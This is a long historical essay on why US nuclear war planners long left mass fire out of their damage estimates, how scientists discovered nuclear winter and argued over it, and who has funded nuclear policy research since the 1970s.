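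The testers even kept fire out of the experiments. A famous series of photographs shows an explosion in Nevada destroying a house on March 17, 1953. The testers had made the house highly resistant to fire. For such tests they painted walls white to reflect the flash, hung metal blinds in the windows and left out gas and electricity. John Lewis, who began working on weapons tests in 1951, recalled that his colleagues separated heat from blast so that the two would not interact. His account appears in *Book Review on Fire* (2005), an exchange of letters in Physics Today about Eden's book. Results from these fire-resistant structures gradually replaced the Japanese data and attention to fire faded, which Lewis called a kind of "group-think".

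The analysts could predict blast but not fire because they had studied blast for years and had hardly studied fire. They came to attribute the difference to the nature of blast and fire rather than to how much they had studied each. According to Spinardi, one substantial study of fire did not distinguish mass fires from fires that spread from a few points. It produced no method of prediction, which seemed to confirm that fire was unpredictable.

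American bombers burned down much of Tokyo in 1945, which is awkward for this account. Curtis LeMay, who commanded that campaign, later ran SAC, the nuclear bomber force, which in the early postwar years mainly planned to level cities. But SAC got its estimates of how hard each target was to destroy from an Air Force intelligence office that considered only blast. That office's calculations still reflected the old doctrine after the commanders had largely stopped following it.

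### The objections of 1960

Other people with access to the secrets did think about fire. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004), a collection of declassified documents, includes a 1952 study in which RAND analysts expected a five-megaton bomb to cause a firestorm as far as four miles from ground zero. The analysts briefed officials up to President Truman on the study.

In 1960 a new planning staff under SAC's commander wrote the first unified American plan for nuclear war. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, told his senior officers that many firestorms were certain, and that even the facilities wrecked beyond repair at Hiroshima would not have met the planners' standard for damage. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist and the White House science adviser, warned President Eisenhower that the planners had counted only blast. Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates raised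 the same objection. The staff replied in a June 1961 study that firestorms "may or may not occur".

After that exchange, fire was no longer strictly a blind spot, because the planners knew of the objection and had a reason for rejecting it. It seems significant that the objections came from an admiral and a chemist, neither of whom had trained in Air Force target intelligence. But Burke, the admiral, had another motive, since he saw the new staff as an Air Force attempt to seize control of nuclear planning.

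The government also paid for research on nuclear fires. The Nautilus Institute's *Lynn Eden/Hal Brode Nuclear Correspondence*, a catalogue of papers that Eden collected, lists several meetings in the late 1960s and early 1970s where contractors for the Office of Civil Defense discussed fire. The topics included shelters, fire departments and the spread of fire between buildings. These researchers were trying to protect American cities, not to predict whether a bomb would destroy a Soviet factory.

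### Brode's method

Harold Brode, the physicist who finally brought fire into the planners' own system, was an insider who had spent the first decades of his career studying blast. In the late 1970s he persuaded the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and then the Defense Nuclear Agency, to fund a small team at the company Pacific-Sierra Research.

Researchers who thought firestorms unpredictable had modeled how fire passes from one place to the next, so their results depended on many local details. Brode's team treated the whole burning region as one system. So many fires would start at once that they would create their own winds, and the outside weather would matter much less. The team estimated how many fires would come from the flash, how many from blast damage such as broken gas lines, and how far embers would spread them. In 1983 Brode and his colleague Richard Small concluded that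 fire predictions could be as reliable as blast predictions. This was a modest standard, since blast ranges could be wrong by as much as 30 percent even in simple conditions, according to a 1990 guide for the Defense Nuclear Agency.

Brode also expressed his results in a form that fit the vulnerability numbers, so planners could add fire without replacing their system. His funding grew after 1983, when scientists began debating whether smoke from burning cities could cool the climate. By the early 1990s, his team and the war planners had predicted combined fire and blast damage for 50 sample targets and then for 300.

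In early 1991 the government came close to using the method in its war plan. Then the Soviet threat receded, budgets shrank and officers who knew the work moved to other posts. Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the planning staff's deputy director, canceled further research. He did not believe fire was predictable and thought the attack was devastating enough already. "Fire is gravy," he said. Eden writes that the project was shelved by the end of 1991, though in her reply to her critics she dates the decision against rethinking fire to 1992.

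Colley was right that a planner who must be sure of destroying a target can safely ignore the extra damage from fire. But an estimate of deaths that leaves out fire may be too low. In 2002, when India and Pakistan seemed close to war, American officials wanted to warn both governments of the consequences. The intelligence estimate they used, 12 million dead, left out mass fire. Eden is sure that the true figure would have been much higher. That is less certain than she suggests, because the two countries' bombs were probably well below 100 kilotons, and her argument about range is weaker for bombs that small.

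### The dispute over Eden's account

The physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005), in his review of *Whole World on Fire*, accused Eden of seeing a conspiracy to hide the effects of fire. She answered in *Book Review on Fire* that she had argued vigorously against attributing the omission to organizational interests. Brode and Lewis, who would probably have known of a conspiracy, said there had been none and defended the book. Zimmerman then conceded that perhaps he should not have used the word "conspiracy". His mistake is understandable, because the summary of Eden's *City on Fire* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says that by ignoring fire, planners "were able to demand a far larger nuclear arsenal than necessary", which sounds like a motive.

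Interests may have played a larger part than she allows. In February 1957 Captain John Morse, an assistant to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, described a Pentagon study that found smaller bombs would be enough if planners counted all of a bomb's effects. According to Morse, the Pentagon suppressed the study and destroyed every copy. He mentioned fallout rather than fire, but people who merely lacked expertise would have had no reason to destroy the study.

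Zimmerman also objected to the height of the imaginary explosion over the Pentagon. He first misdescribed it as a 100-kiloton bomb on the ground, and later apologized. But he maintained that a 300-kiloton bomb should go off at about 5,000 feet for a fair comparison with Hiroshima, because a higher burst spreads the blast over a wider area. Brode replied that 1,500 feet was a reasonable choice against a building as massive as the Pentagon.

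Both are right, and their disagreement affects how large the gap between fire and blast damage looks. Scaling Postol's figures down to 300 kilotons, a bomb exploding at about 4,400 feet would knock down wooden houses out to about 2.7 miles. Fire reaching 3.5 to 4.6 miles would still cover 1.7 to 3 times that area. This fits the estimate that fire doubles the damage, which Eden has called very conservative. Her figure of two to five times the distance would suit sturdier buildings, which blast destroys only at closer range.

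In the same review, Zimmerman wrote that blast did more damage than fire at Hiroshima, but that bombs above about 100 kilotons are mainly fire weapons, as the physicist Hans Bethe had pointed out in Scientific American in 1950. If physicists knew this in 1950, the planners' neglect of fire is harder to excuse, which helps Eden's case.

Zimmerman also defends the planners on the grounds that nobody had a reliable way to calculate mass fires before the 1980s. Eden answers that nobody had one because the government had put its effort into blast. Brode told her that fire could have entered the calculations in 1948, 1954 or 1958. He was hardly neutral, and his claim can't be tested. But the 1963 treaty against testing in the atmosphere, as Zimmerman himself observes, made further large experiments impossible, so nobody could later measure what the testers had neglected.

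The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson criticized Eden for taking sides in a scientific dispute that was still open. Eden says she had meant to stay neutral, but Postol and Brode persuaded her because they reasoned from simple physics, explained where their opponents had gone wrong and matched the historical data. She also accepted the political scientist David Dessler's point that people may go on arguing after the science is settled. She acknowledges that Postol and Brode could still be wrong. Spinardi, who admired the book, thought the model had a "questionable empirical basis" and that people accepted it for its elegance. Only two cities have suffered a nuclear attack, and the planners denied that one of them, Nagasaki, had a firestorm. If Brode was wrong, the planners were right to leave out fire, but they had decided to do so without investigating it properly.

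Gusterson also wanted to know how other countries had planned. Eden agreed that this was perhaps the most important extension of her work. She had asked historians about Britain and a few retired generals about Russia, but got no clear answer. Britain would be a good test because its air force had believed in burning cities. If British nuclear planners also counted only blast, American precision bombing can hardly be the main reason fire was left out.

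The historian of technology Thomas Hughes (2006), in *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire*, suggested that planners may have found firestorms too horrible to think about, or feared that the public would. Eden had looked for signs of this, but the officers she studied showed no particular sensitivity about fire and no fear that their calculations would become public. Hughes himself quotes LeMay talking cheerfully about cities "we'd roasted". Eden allows that research on more senior officers might find more repugnance. She also describes a briefing on the war plan at which somebody asked how many people it would kill. The briefing officer replied that they were talking about "counter-military operations" and went on with his slides. Eden attributes his reply to the planners' frame, but Hughes could fairly read it as a way of not thinking about the dead.

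Eden's account is most convincing for the years up to about 1960. The doctrine, the hiring, the test houses and the vulnerability numbers all favored blast, and even Zimmerman blames inertia. Her account explains less about the later period, when senior officials had pointed out the omission and a working method eventually existed. By then the planners also had rivalries and had budgets to defend, and some sincerely doubted the physics.

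### After the decision

Interest in fire damage revived in the mid-1990s. Brode wrote a guide to nuclear fire for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency in 2000. In September 2004 he spoke about fire damage at a workshop in Albuquerque that reexamined the data from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A month later, Eden learned that the government had no program to add fire to the war plan, only a small effort to predict unintended fire damage around targets. The plan's calculations are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether that has changed.

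## How atmospheric scientists found nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is a period of cold and darkness that could follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight over much of the world. Planners who left fire out of their damage estimates had little reason to study its smoke. But nobody else quantified the effect either until 1982, 37 years after Hiroshima burned, according to a 1985 report in Physics Today. The first to do so were two atmospheric chemists, Paul Crutzen of the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in Germany and John Birks of the University of Colorado. In May 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published Birks's history of the discovery, whose title traces it to supersonic airliners, ozone and wildfire smoke.

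### From fires to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion over a city starts many fires at once, and burning buildings and plastics produce more soot than burning trees. The heat carries the smoke upward. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain and settling remove smoke within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometers up, has almost no rain, and its air mixes slowly because it gets warmer with height, so soot can stay there for years. Soot can also climb after the fire is out, because it absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which rises and carries the soot with it. Some of the soot from the 2019 and 2020 Australian wildfires reached 35 kilometers this way.

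Sunlight decreases exponentially as the amount of smoke increases. If there are *m* grams of smoke above each square meter of ground, and each gram absorbs as much light as a black sheet of *k* square meters, the share of sunlight that gets through is e^(−*km*). In the 1980s researchers considered about 200 million metric tons of smoke spread over the middle half of the Northern Hemisphere, or about 1.6 grams per square meter. If *k* is 3, a round number for illustration, less than 1 percent of the sunlight reaches the ground. Half as much smoke would still let only about 9 percent through, so when the amount of smoke is large, even a badly wrong estimate of it doesn't change the result much.

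Smoke blocks sunlight much better than it blocks the infrared heat leaving the ground, so the land loses heat faster than sunlight replaces it. The interiors of continents cool within days. Oceans store more heat, so they cool more slowly but stay cold longer. Rainfall drops, growing seasons shorten, and crops fail even in countries that no bomb has hit. Brian Toon, one of the discoverers of nuclear winter, argues that these effects could kill about ten times as many people as the explosions, according to CISAC's announcement of his October 2026 lecture, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026).

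### Ozone, Mars and the dinosaurs

Crutzen's work on aircraft exhaust led him to study nuclear war. Around 1970, when Americans were arguing about supersonic airliners, he and the chemist Harold Johnston warned that nitrogen oxides in the exhaust could destroy stratospheric ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Nuclear fireballs also produce nitrogen oxides. The social scientist Brian Martin (1988) finds it ironic that the first researchers to study what bomb tests had done to ozone wanted to show that the airliners were harmless, and that others pointed out only later that a full-scale nuclear war could be catastrophic for the ozone layer.

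In the early 1980s the environmental journal Ambio, published by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, was planning a special issue on nuclear war. The peace movement was growing fast, and Martin thinks this made such projects more likely. The editors asked Crutzen to write about the atmosphere, and he and Birks began with ozone. Their model showed no significant loss, because the superpowers had been replacing their largest bombs with a larger number of small ones, whose fireballs would not carry nitrogen oxides as far into the stratosphere.

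Then they thought of smoke, which Crutzen had recently sampled in Brazil to check a claim about forest burning and carbon dioxide (historian Spencer Weart, *Wintry Doom*, American Institute of Physics, 2022). Quick calculations showed that smoke from a nuclear war could absorb much of the sunlight. They published the result in June 1982 as "The atmosphere after a nuclear war: Twilight at noon".

Other scientists came to the same problem through research on the extinction of the dinosaurs. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid had raised enough dust 65 million years ago to shut out the sun and starve most animals. In March 1981 William Moran, at the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academy of Sciences, saw that nuclear explosions might raise dust in a similar way. The Council held two meetings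 on the question. At the second, in April 1982, Richard Turco presented estimates of the dust, based on work he was doing with Toon and others on the asteroid. He and a colleague also told the panel about Crutzen and Birks's work on smoke.

Toon and James Pollack had learned about dust by studying Mars, where a giant storm had cooled the planet, and had then worked with the astronomer Carl Sagan on volcanoes. Turco, Toon, Thomas Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan, soon known by their initials, TTAPS, put smoke and dust into one model and calculated the cooling. In 1985 the Council published a full report on the subject. Its appendix, the National Academies' *Evolution of Knowledge About Long-Term Nuclear Effects*, attributes the discovery to "a series of unplanned, separate scientific developments".

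These scientists were partly insiders, with government money and computers. Turco worked for R&D Associates, a defense contractor, which issued the group's long report in 1983. Two of the others worked for NASA and came under pressure there not to present their results, according to the National Security Archive's *Documents from the Origin of Nuclear Winter Theory* (2022). But they had learned their methods by studying other planets and prehistoric disasters.

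### What the insiders had known

The weapons establishment had asked about climate several times. Between 1949 and 1959 two government projects, Gabriel and Sunshine, studied worldwide fallout. In 1956 the Weather Bureau wrote in an unpublicized study that a war might conceivably throw up enough dust to start an ice age. Two years later Robert Cutler, the national security assistant, told President Eisenhower that nobody knew what a nuclear war would do to the weather or crops.

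In 1965 Robert Ayres of the Hudson Institute, a defense think tank, published three volumes on the environmental effects of nuclear war, including fire. According to the National Academies appendix, Ayres thought very severe effects possible but lacked the data to make a convincing case. In 1966 E. S. Batten of RAND, another defense think tank, wrote a 50-page memorandum on nuclear war, weather and climate that assessed the dust from bombs that explode at ground level. Livermore, one of the two laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, also studied dust in the 1960s.

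The National Academy's report of 1975 was mostly about ozone, because research on aircraft had just drawn attention to it. The report estimated that a large war could destroy about half of the world's ozone. It concluded that dust from 10,000 megatons of explosions would probably cool the Earth no more than the eruption of Krakatau had in 1883, but it could not rule out "climatic changes of a more dramatic nature". The biologist Paul Ehrlich and his colleagues objected in 1977 that the report dismissed smoke from vast firestorms, which they thought might cause human extinction. Ehrlich had speculated about smoke as early as 1970, but he had not calculated its effects.

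Smoke was therefore a blind spot in the strict sense, though many researchers shared it. Funders' influence is the weakest explanation. The US government funded studies of dust, fallout and climate at RAND, Livermore and the Weather Bureau, and nobody seems to have told the researchers to avoid smoke. Soviet scientists, who had a different funder, did not find the effect before the 1980s either.

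Missing science explains more of the omission. In 1966 nobody could have calculated the cooling well, because the work on Martian dust and volcanic haze came later. But estimating the darkness required much less science. In 1950 smoke from a forest fire in western Canada had crossed the continent and made Washington several degrees cooler than forecast. Anyone with a rough figure for how much combustible material a city contains could have attempted something like Crutzen and Birks's first calculation. Thomas Palmer, a critic, pointed out in *Nuclear Winter Hysterics*, a 1989 letter to The Scientist, that researchers had studied large wartime fires for many years. He meant to belittle the discovery, but his point makes the omission harder to excuse.

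That leaves lack of interest as the main cause. Researchers had looked for harm in what the bomb itself produced or threw up, such as radioactive debris, dust and nitrogen oxides, but the smoke would come from burning cities. Military researchers had another reason to neglect smoke because, as Martin suggests, immediate effects matter most for fighting a war. That can't explain why the civilian Academy panel also gave smoke so little attention.

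### The weapons laboratory checks the result

About a year after Crutzen and Birks published, insiders confirmed that the problem was serious. In August 1983 a team at Livermore that included Michael MacCracken, a former doctoral student of the physicist Edward Teller, finished an internal study. The National Security Archive obtained the study and described it in 2024, in a text Portside also published as *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024). The team considered a war in which 6,300 warheads with a total yield of 5,300 megatons burned 13 billion metric tons of fuel in cities and forests. It estimated that sunlight at the surface in the Northern Hemisphere could fall by 90 percent or more. The model assumed that normal weather would keep removing the smoke. The team called this assumption clearly invalid but had no tools to do better.

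Teller, who had founded the laboratory, had never thought of a climate effect and wanted to refute or weaken the new claims. He published a critical article in Nature with help from Livermore's staff, but conceded that nobody had ruled out nuclear winter. Other files in the National Security Archive's collection show that the Defense Nuclear Agency expected "atmospheric trauma" and that a 1988 interagency study projected severe disruption of food supplies. In 1985 a consulting firm warned the Pentagon that moving people from cities to the countryside might not help them survive in the long run, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*.

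Official models of the consequences of nuclear war changed much less than the research did. *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (2026), a Physics Today article by Robock, Xia and Mian, quotes a 2024 National Academies report that found the Defense Department's modeling still covered mainly blast and some fallout, without the longer-term effects. After forty years of warnings, this omission is no longer an oversight. Some strategists argue that dwelling on such harm could weaken deterrence, because an enemy might conclude that the United States would not dare to use its weapons.

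### The first estimates and the milder ones

TTAPS published its results in Science in December 1983, after Sagan had already announced them in Parade, a Sunday newspaper supplement with a circulation of 30 million. The group openly wanted to promote arms control. Martin examined its paper and the companion paper on biological effects, by Ehrlich and others, and found that many of the technical choices favored the worst case.

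TTAPS reported that a war of only 100 megatons could cause nuclear winter. The scenario had 1,000 bombs, not the 100 bombs on 100 cities that many readers pictured, and the group had chosen targets that would burn well. The model was also one-dimensional. It treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with sunlight averaged over the year, and could not show winds carrying warmth from the oceans to the land. TTAPS said in the text that the oceans would moderate the cooling, but the summary gave the extreme figures for land. Ehrlich and his colleagues raised the possibility of human extinction without explaining how everyone would die. Martin points to Tasmania as a place where people might survive, since it has hydroelectric power, many sheep and few people, and lies far from the likely targets.

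He found the critics no more neutral. Several had dismissed other environmental warnings, including the one about supersonic aircraft, and they mostly attacked the models without building their own. Much of the dispute was about the burden of proof. TTAPS and their allies thought it enough to show that a catastrophe was possible, while the critics wanted to know what was likely.

Better models soon gave milder results. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who had done early work on the problem, argued that "nuclear fall" was a better name, though they resisted the conclusion that the basic idea was wrong. By 1990 the five TTAPS authors had lowered their estimates, as Browne (1990) reported in *Nuclear winter theorists pull back*. Estimates have since become more alarming again. Modern climate models can simulate the smoke, the oceans and the sea ice for years, and researchers now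 connect them to models of crops and fisheries.

| Estimate | War | Smoke or fuel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTAPS, 1983 | 5,000 megatons in the main case | Smoke and dust | Freezing on land for up to several months; cooling of at most about 35 °C |
| Livermore, 1983 | 5,300 megatons | 13 billion tons of fuel burned | Northern land 5–10 °C colder on average; up to 30 °C in continental interiors |
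| Robock and colleagues, 2026 | India and Pakistan | 5 million tons of soot | Production of four main crops down about 12% in the first year |
| Robock and colleagues, 2026 | United States and Russia | 150 million tons of soot | About 6 billion deaths from famine |

The last figure assumes that international trade stops and that each country feeds as many people as it can at a minimum ration while the rest starve. It also assumes that people waste no food, eat half of their livestock in the first year and eat half of the crops they now feed to animals. It leaves out damage to transport, fertilizer supplies and public order, which would make things worse. Robock and colleagues therefore think that current models probably underestimate the harm. That is plausible for the effects of soot in the stratosphere, but the estimate takes the soot's presence there as given.

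### How much soot, and how high

Scientists now mostly agree that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the Earth substantially. They disagree about whether that much would get there, as the Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* explains. That depends first on the fuel, and nobody has good figures for how much material in a modern city would burn. Building standards have changed since the great urban fires, and rubble may burn differently from standing buildings. In 1945 American bombers burned about 460 square kilometers in 69 Japanese cities. Nobody has detected any cooling from the smoke, but the records are too uncertain to rule it out.

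A simulation at Los Alamos, the other American weapons laboratory, found little danger of nuclear winter from a regional war, but it left moisture out of its fires. Water vapor in a rising plume condenses into cloud and releases heat, which pushes the plume higher. Tarshish and Romps, in *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere* (2022), calculated that a dry plume about a kilometer or two above the ground would have to be at least 60 °C hotter than its surroundings to reach the stratosphere. Their simulated dry plumes had less than half the necessary heat, but their moist plumes reached the stratosphere. This is a serious objection to dry simulations, but it does not show how much soot would reach the stratosphere, since rain from the same clouds could remove much of it.

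The atmospheric scientist David Romps has since found evidence of the cloud's height in the flight log of the Enola Gay, the plane that bombed Hiroshima (Starr, 2026, *2 Words in an Overlooked Flight Log Reveal a Chilling Detail*). Ninety-seven minutes after the explosion, when the plane was about 750 kilometers away and 7.4 kilometers up, the navigator wrote "CLOUD GONE". According to a military memorandum, the crew lost sight of the cloud because of haze, not the curve of the Earth, so its top must still have been above the horizon. If light traveled in straight lines, the cloud would have had to be about 15 kilometers high. Air bends light slightly around the Earth, and after allowing for this and other uncertainties, Romps's team put the minimum height at 11.3 kilometers with 95 percent confidence.

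That is high in the troposphere, where sunlight might lift the soot further, but not clearly in the stratosphere. The result also depends heavily on one sentence in a memorandum. Still, the Hiroshima bomb was small by modern standards, and the finding makes it harder to argue that smoke from a burning city would stay low.

Wildfires provided another check in 2017, when smoke from forest fires reached the stratosphere and researchers could watch what happened to it. According to Popular Science's *Recent wildfire smoke was so devastating*, the smoke lasted about 40 percent less time than they had calculated because reactive oxygen molecules broke it down. There was too little smoke to test any effect on climate.

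### Research money and two new reviews

Washington paid for research on nuclear winter while the public was worried about it. In the mid-1980s, an Interagency Research Program linked the work of several government laboratories. In *Nuclear Winter* (1986), congressional auditors at GAO called the theory plausible but found large gaps in the research on fire. Research mostly stopped after the Cold War and revived in the 2000s, when India and Pakistan were building up their arsenals, but the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) judged that government interest had remained low.

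Private money has filled some of the gap. Robock and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the key federal agencies had no money for the subject. Rutgers University, where Robock works, lists a $4 million program supported by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks. The institute was not a neutral funder, since in 2022 it had given Robock, Toon, Turco and the modeler Georgiy Stenchikov an award for their work on nuclear winter. A field that depends on a few sympathetic donors may have trouble persuading skeptics, even if its results are right.

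Congress ordered a new review in its defense bill for 2021, and the National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in June 2025. The committee described four possible wars, with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads, but ran no models and did not predict their outcomes. It considered climate models fairly reliable but had much less confidence in current knowledge of fires in modern cities and of how societies would respond, and it warned that the uncertainties accumulate from each step to the next. It also noted that many earlier studies had assumed far larger arsenals than exist today.

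The committee asked the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories, to bring experts together to work on realistic war scenarios and to coordinate better maps of what could burn in cities. It also wanted federal agencies to support formal comparisons of several groups' models run on the same assumptions, as climate scientists have long done. Robock and colleagues read the report as confirming that severe effects are no longer in question. Their reading goes further than the committee's summary, which leaves open how much soot would rise.

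The United Nations is conducting a separate study. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted overwhelmingly to create an expert panel, which is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war on climate, farming, health and the world economy. The panel is also studying radioactive fallout, which was outside the scope of the National Academies committee. A group of consultants prepared an earlier UN study for the Secretary-General, which the General Assembly had requested in 1985 and 1986.

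## Who has paid for nuclear policy research since the 1970s

Nuclear policy research, like research on nuclear winter, came to depend on a few private donors. From the 1970s, American foundations funded university centers on nuclear weapons policy and many of the people who trained there. Weapons manufacturers, and governments that rely on nuclear weapons, also give money to many of the think tanks that advise on the subject.

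### The Ford Foundation's grants of 1973

McGeorge Bundy, who became president of the Ford Foundation in 1966, had been a dean at Harvard and then President Kennedy's national security adviser. He and Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist who had advised President Eisenhower on disarmament, worried that the arms control experts of the Second World War generation would leave no successors. According to one story, they sketched a plan for university centers on a napkin over martinis in Aspen, Colorado. Steven Miller, who has long worked at the Harvard center and collected its early history, says only that it might be true.

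It is more certain that Bundy made the program a personal priority and bypassed the foundation's usual procedures. In March 1973, after a panel of consultants he had convened reported, the board set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on international security and arms control. The foundation picked a few universities on its own initiative, and a university without a friend there had little chance of getting a grant. Harvard received $3 million, two-thirds of the total, for a center that Doty directed. Cornell received $400,000 over five years, and MIT and an institute in Geneva also received grants. More than 400 research fellows passed through the Harvard center in its first 25 years.

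Ford said in its annual report that the grants were for training scholars and scientists who could give "expert guidance on arms control issues". Arms control means negotiated limits on weapons, rather than disarmament, which would eliminate them. This focus suited a government that meant to keep its weapons and wanted advice on managing them. During the 1970s the superpowers signed several arms control agreements while their arsenals went on growing. Arms control still had opponents on the right, who thought the United States could win an arms race, so Ford's position was near the middle of the debate in Washington.

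The omission of disarmament was probably deliberate. As Kennedy's adviser, Bundy had opposed informal talks between American and Soviet scientists proposed by Leo Szilard, a physicist well known as a maverick and a campaigner for disarmament. At Ford, he funded such talks between more established scientists.

The grant to Cornell shows that he could tolerate some dissent. The chemist Franklin Long had founded a program there in 1970 and deliberately put "peace" in its name, where the other centers used "international security". Its first study covered civilian casualties from American bombing in Indochina and, unusually for the time, the lasting environmental damage.

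### The MacArthur Foundation

The MacArthur Foundation of Chicago began its nuclear program in 1984 and has since made nearly 2,000 grants worth roughly $550 million, according to its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. Jerome Wiesner, the board member behind the program, had been a science adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson and thought the nuclear establishment needed new people. Kennette Benedict, a later director of the program, recalls in *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking* (Benedict, Platz and Schlater) that many young Americans had avoided international security after the Vietnam War, and that those who remained in the field thought mostly about deterrence. Wiesner hoped graduate students would ask "rude questions".

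The first director was Ruth Adams, a former editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In seven years she gave $133 million to 655 recipients, and she encouraged work in anthropology, sociology and literature. MacArthur also funded lawyers, biologists, artists and antinuclear activists. One grant paid for American scientists to take measurements with Soviet colleagues aboard a Soviet warship armed with cruise missiles.

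The MacArthur Foundation says its grantees supplied many of the ideas behind the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991, through which the United States helped dismantle former Soviet weapons. Benedict traces the law to a meeting where experts supported by the foundation talked to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. But she dates the meeting to around 1992, after the law had passed, so her recollection is not enough to establish how much the grants contributed.

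Even MacArthur limited what it would fund. In 2015 the scholars Catherine Kelleher and Judith Reppy asked it to support their project on a world without nuclear weapons. By their account, the staff told them to study "Nuclear Stability at Low Numbers" instead. When the foundation later decided to fund a network to rethink deterrence, it chose a Harvard project that had worked mainly within existing deterrence theory and had received more than $20 million from the foundation since 1987.

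Benedict has acknowledged two gaps in her own field. She thinks too much attention to the weapons has "blinded us" to the political tensions that make them dangerous. She also took a long time to realize that many civil rights leaders had opposed nuclear weapons, and that African American leaders had understood the harm that testing did to people in Africa. This counts as a blind spot because anyone in the field could have known it. Martin Luther King discussed nuclear weapons in his Nobel speech.

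From 2015 to 2020 the MacArthur Foundation spent $100 million on a program to strengthen nuclear agreements and eliminate stocks of material usable in weapons. According to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, an outside evaluation found that the grantees had helped reduce nuclear risks but found no "line-of-sight" to the program's goals. In 2021 the foundation announced that it would leave the field after a final round of about $30 million. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) put private nuclear funding at about $47 million a year, of which MacArthur had supplied about $15 million.

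Three other foundations, Ford, W. Alton Jones and Hewlett, had already left because they saw too little effect on policy, according to Onderco (2025), in *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction*. That standard is hard to meet in a field whose main aim is to keep something from happening. MacArthur's exit also undid some of its earlier work. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) reports that nearly half of ten core organizations had found some replacement money. A few grantees said that women and people of color who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, partly because they lacked funding.

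### Money from companies and governments with a stake

In *No such thing as a free donation* (2022), Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas of Sciences Po in Paris studied stakeholder funding in nuclear policy. They started with the top 40 foreign policy think tanks and the top 40 defense think tanks in a 2017 University of Pennsylvania ranking, which came to 53 because the lists overlapped. They dropped Transparency International, which works on corruption, and seven others that published too little about their donors. Most of the remaining 45 were in Europe and the United States, but some were in China, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea.

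The researchers counted two kinds of funder as having a vested interest: companies that develop, make or maintain nuclear weapon systems, and governments that explicitly base their security on nuclear deterrence. There were 39 such governments, including Russia and every member of NATO at the time, among them the United States, Norway and the Netherlands. The researchers included money from embassies, armed forces, and foreign and defense ministries, but not from research councils or aid agencies.

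By this definition, 58 percent of the think tanks had taken money from companies, 91 percent from governments and 56 percent from both. Egeland and Pelopidas report that all 45 had taken money from one or the other ("effectively all" in their abstract), but these percentages imply only 42. Nine of the think tanks belonged to a government or had formal links to one, which may explain the difference.

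The amounts varied widely. The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington disclosed receiving between $1.6 million and $3.6 million from 11 companies in one year, while some think tanks got only a small part of their budget from such companies. Many think tanks did not publish exact sums, and their donor lists rarely showed whether the money went to people working on nuclear weapons.

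In 2020 and 2021 the researchers also interviewed nine current or former think tank analysts and four grant managers, two of whom had worked for governments, one for a weapons company and one for a foundation. All but one or two of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves, and all nine considered this a problem for the field. One said they had avoided topics "all the time" because donors or managers would not like them.

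Direct censorship was rarer. One researcher resigned after a director canceled a project under pressure from its main funder. Another said a government had bankrupted a think tank by withdrawing its grant after the staff questioned deterrence. The weapons company's manager had little interest in the research but hoped recipients would hesitate to contradict the company.

Egeland and Pelopidas give most weight to what they call perspective filtering. Donors decide which people and topics get money, so a field can become one-sided even if every analyst in it is sincere. Their clearest case of a funder blocking a question, taken from historical research, is NATO. In the 1980s its administrators agreed to stall funding for nuclear winter studies and removed the subject from their list of research worth supporting, because they did not want to draw attention to it. Scientists had already published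 the idea, so NATO was avoiding a danger it knew about.

The study shows that the money is widespread and that some people have felt pressure from it, but it cannot show how much the money changes analysts' conclusions. The researchers did not compare the think tanks' publications, and they had no comparison group without such funding, of the kind medical researchers used to measure the effect of drug company money. They found some interviewees by asking others for suggestions, so critics may have referred them to other critics. They say their evidence makes the influence of funding plausible but does not prove it. Their summary, *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, adds that they value the work of many of these think tanks and that close relations with governments or companies may sometimes even help an analyst.

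### Other explanations for a narrow debate

Funders may choose analysts who already agree with them, so that nobody changes their mind for money. Pelopidas argued at the Quincy Institute's panel discussion *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025) that the money still has an effect if it determines whom think tanks hire. He is right if the concern is what a whole field overlooks, because analysts can all be honest and still miss the same things.

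But the donors' influence is hard to separate from other pressures. Think tanks want governments to listen to them, and governments with nuclear weapons seldom want advice on abolishing them. So a think tank would have a reason to avoid the subject even if all its money came from neutral sources. MacArthur's staff apparently steered a project away from disarmament too, although the foundation did not sell weapons.

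Think tanks funded by companies and governments with a stake in nuclear weapons also employ critics of those weapons. Chatham House in London disclosed at least $223,000 from companies and a laboratory involved in nuclear weapons, and about $2 million or more from governments that rely on deterrence. Yet Patricia Lewis, one of its program directors, was a key advocate of the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, as Onderco notes. A former grant manager for a nuclear-armed state's defense ministry told Egeland and Pelopidas that funding potential critics was a good way to avoid a debate. If Chatham House's funders had that aim, their money did not keep Lewis from advocating the ban.

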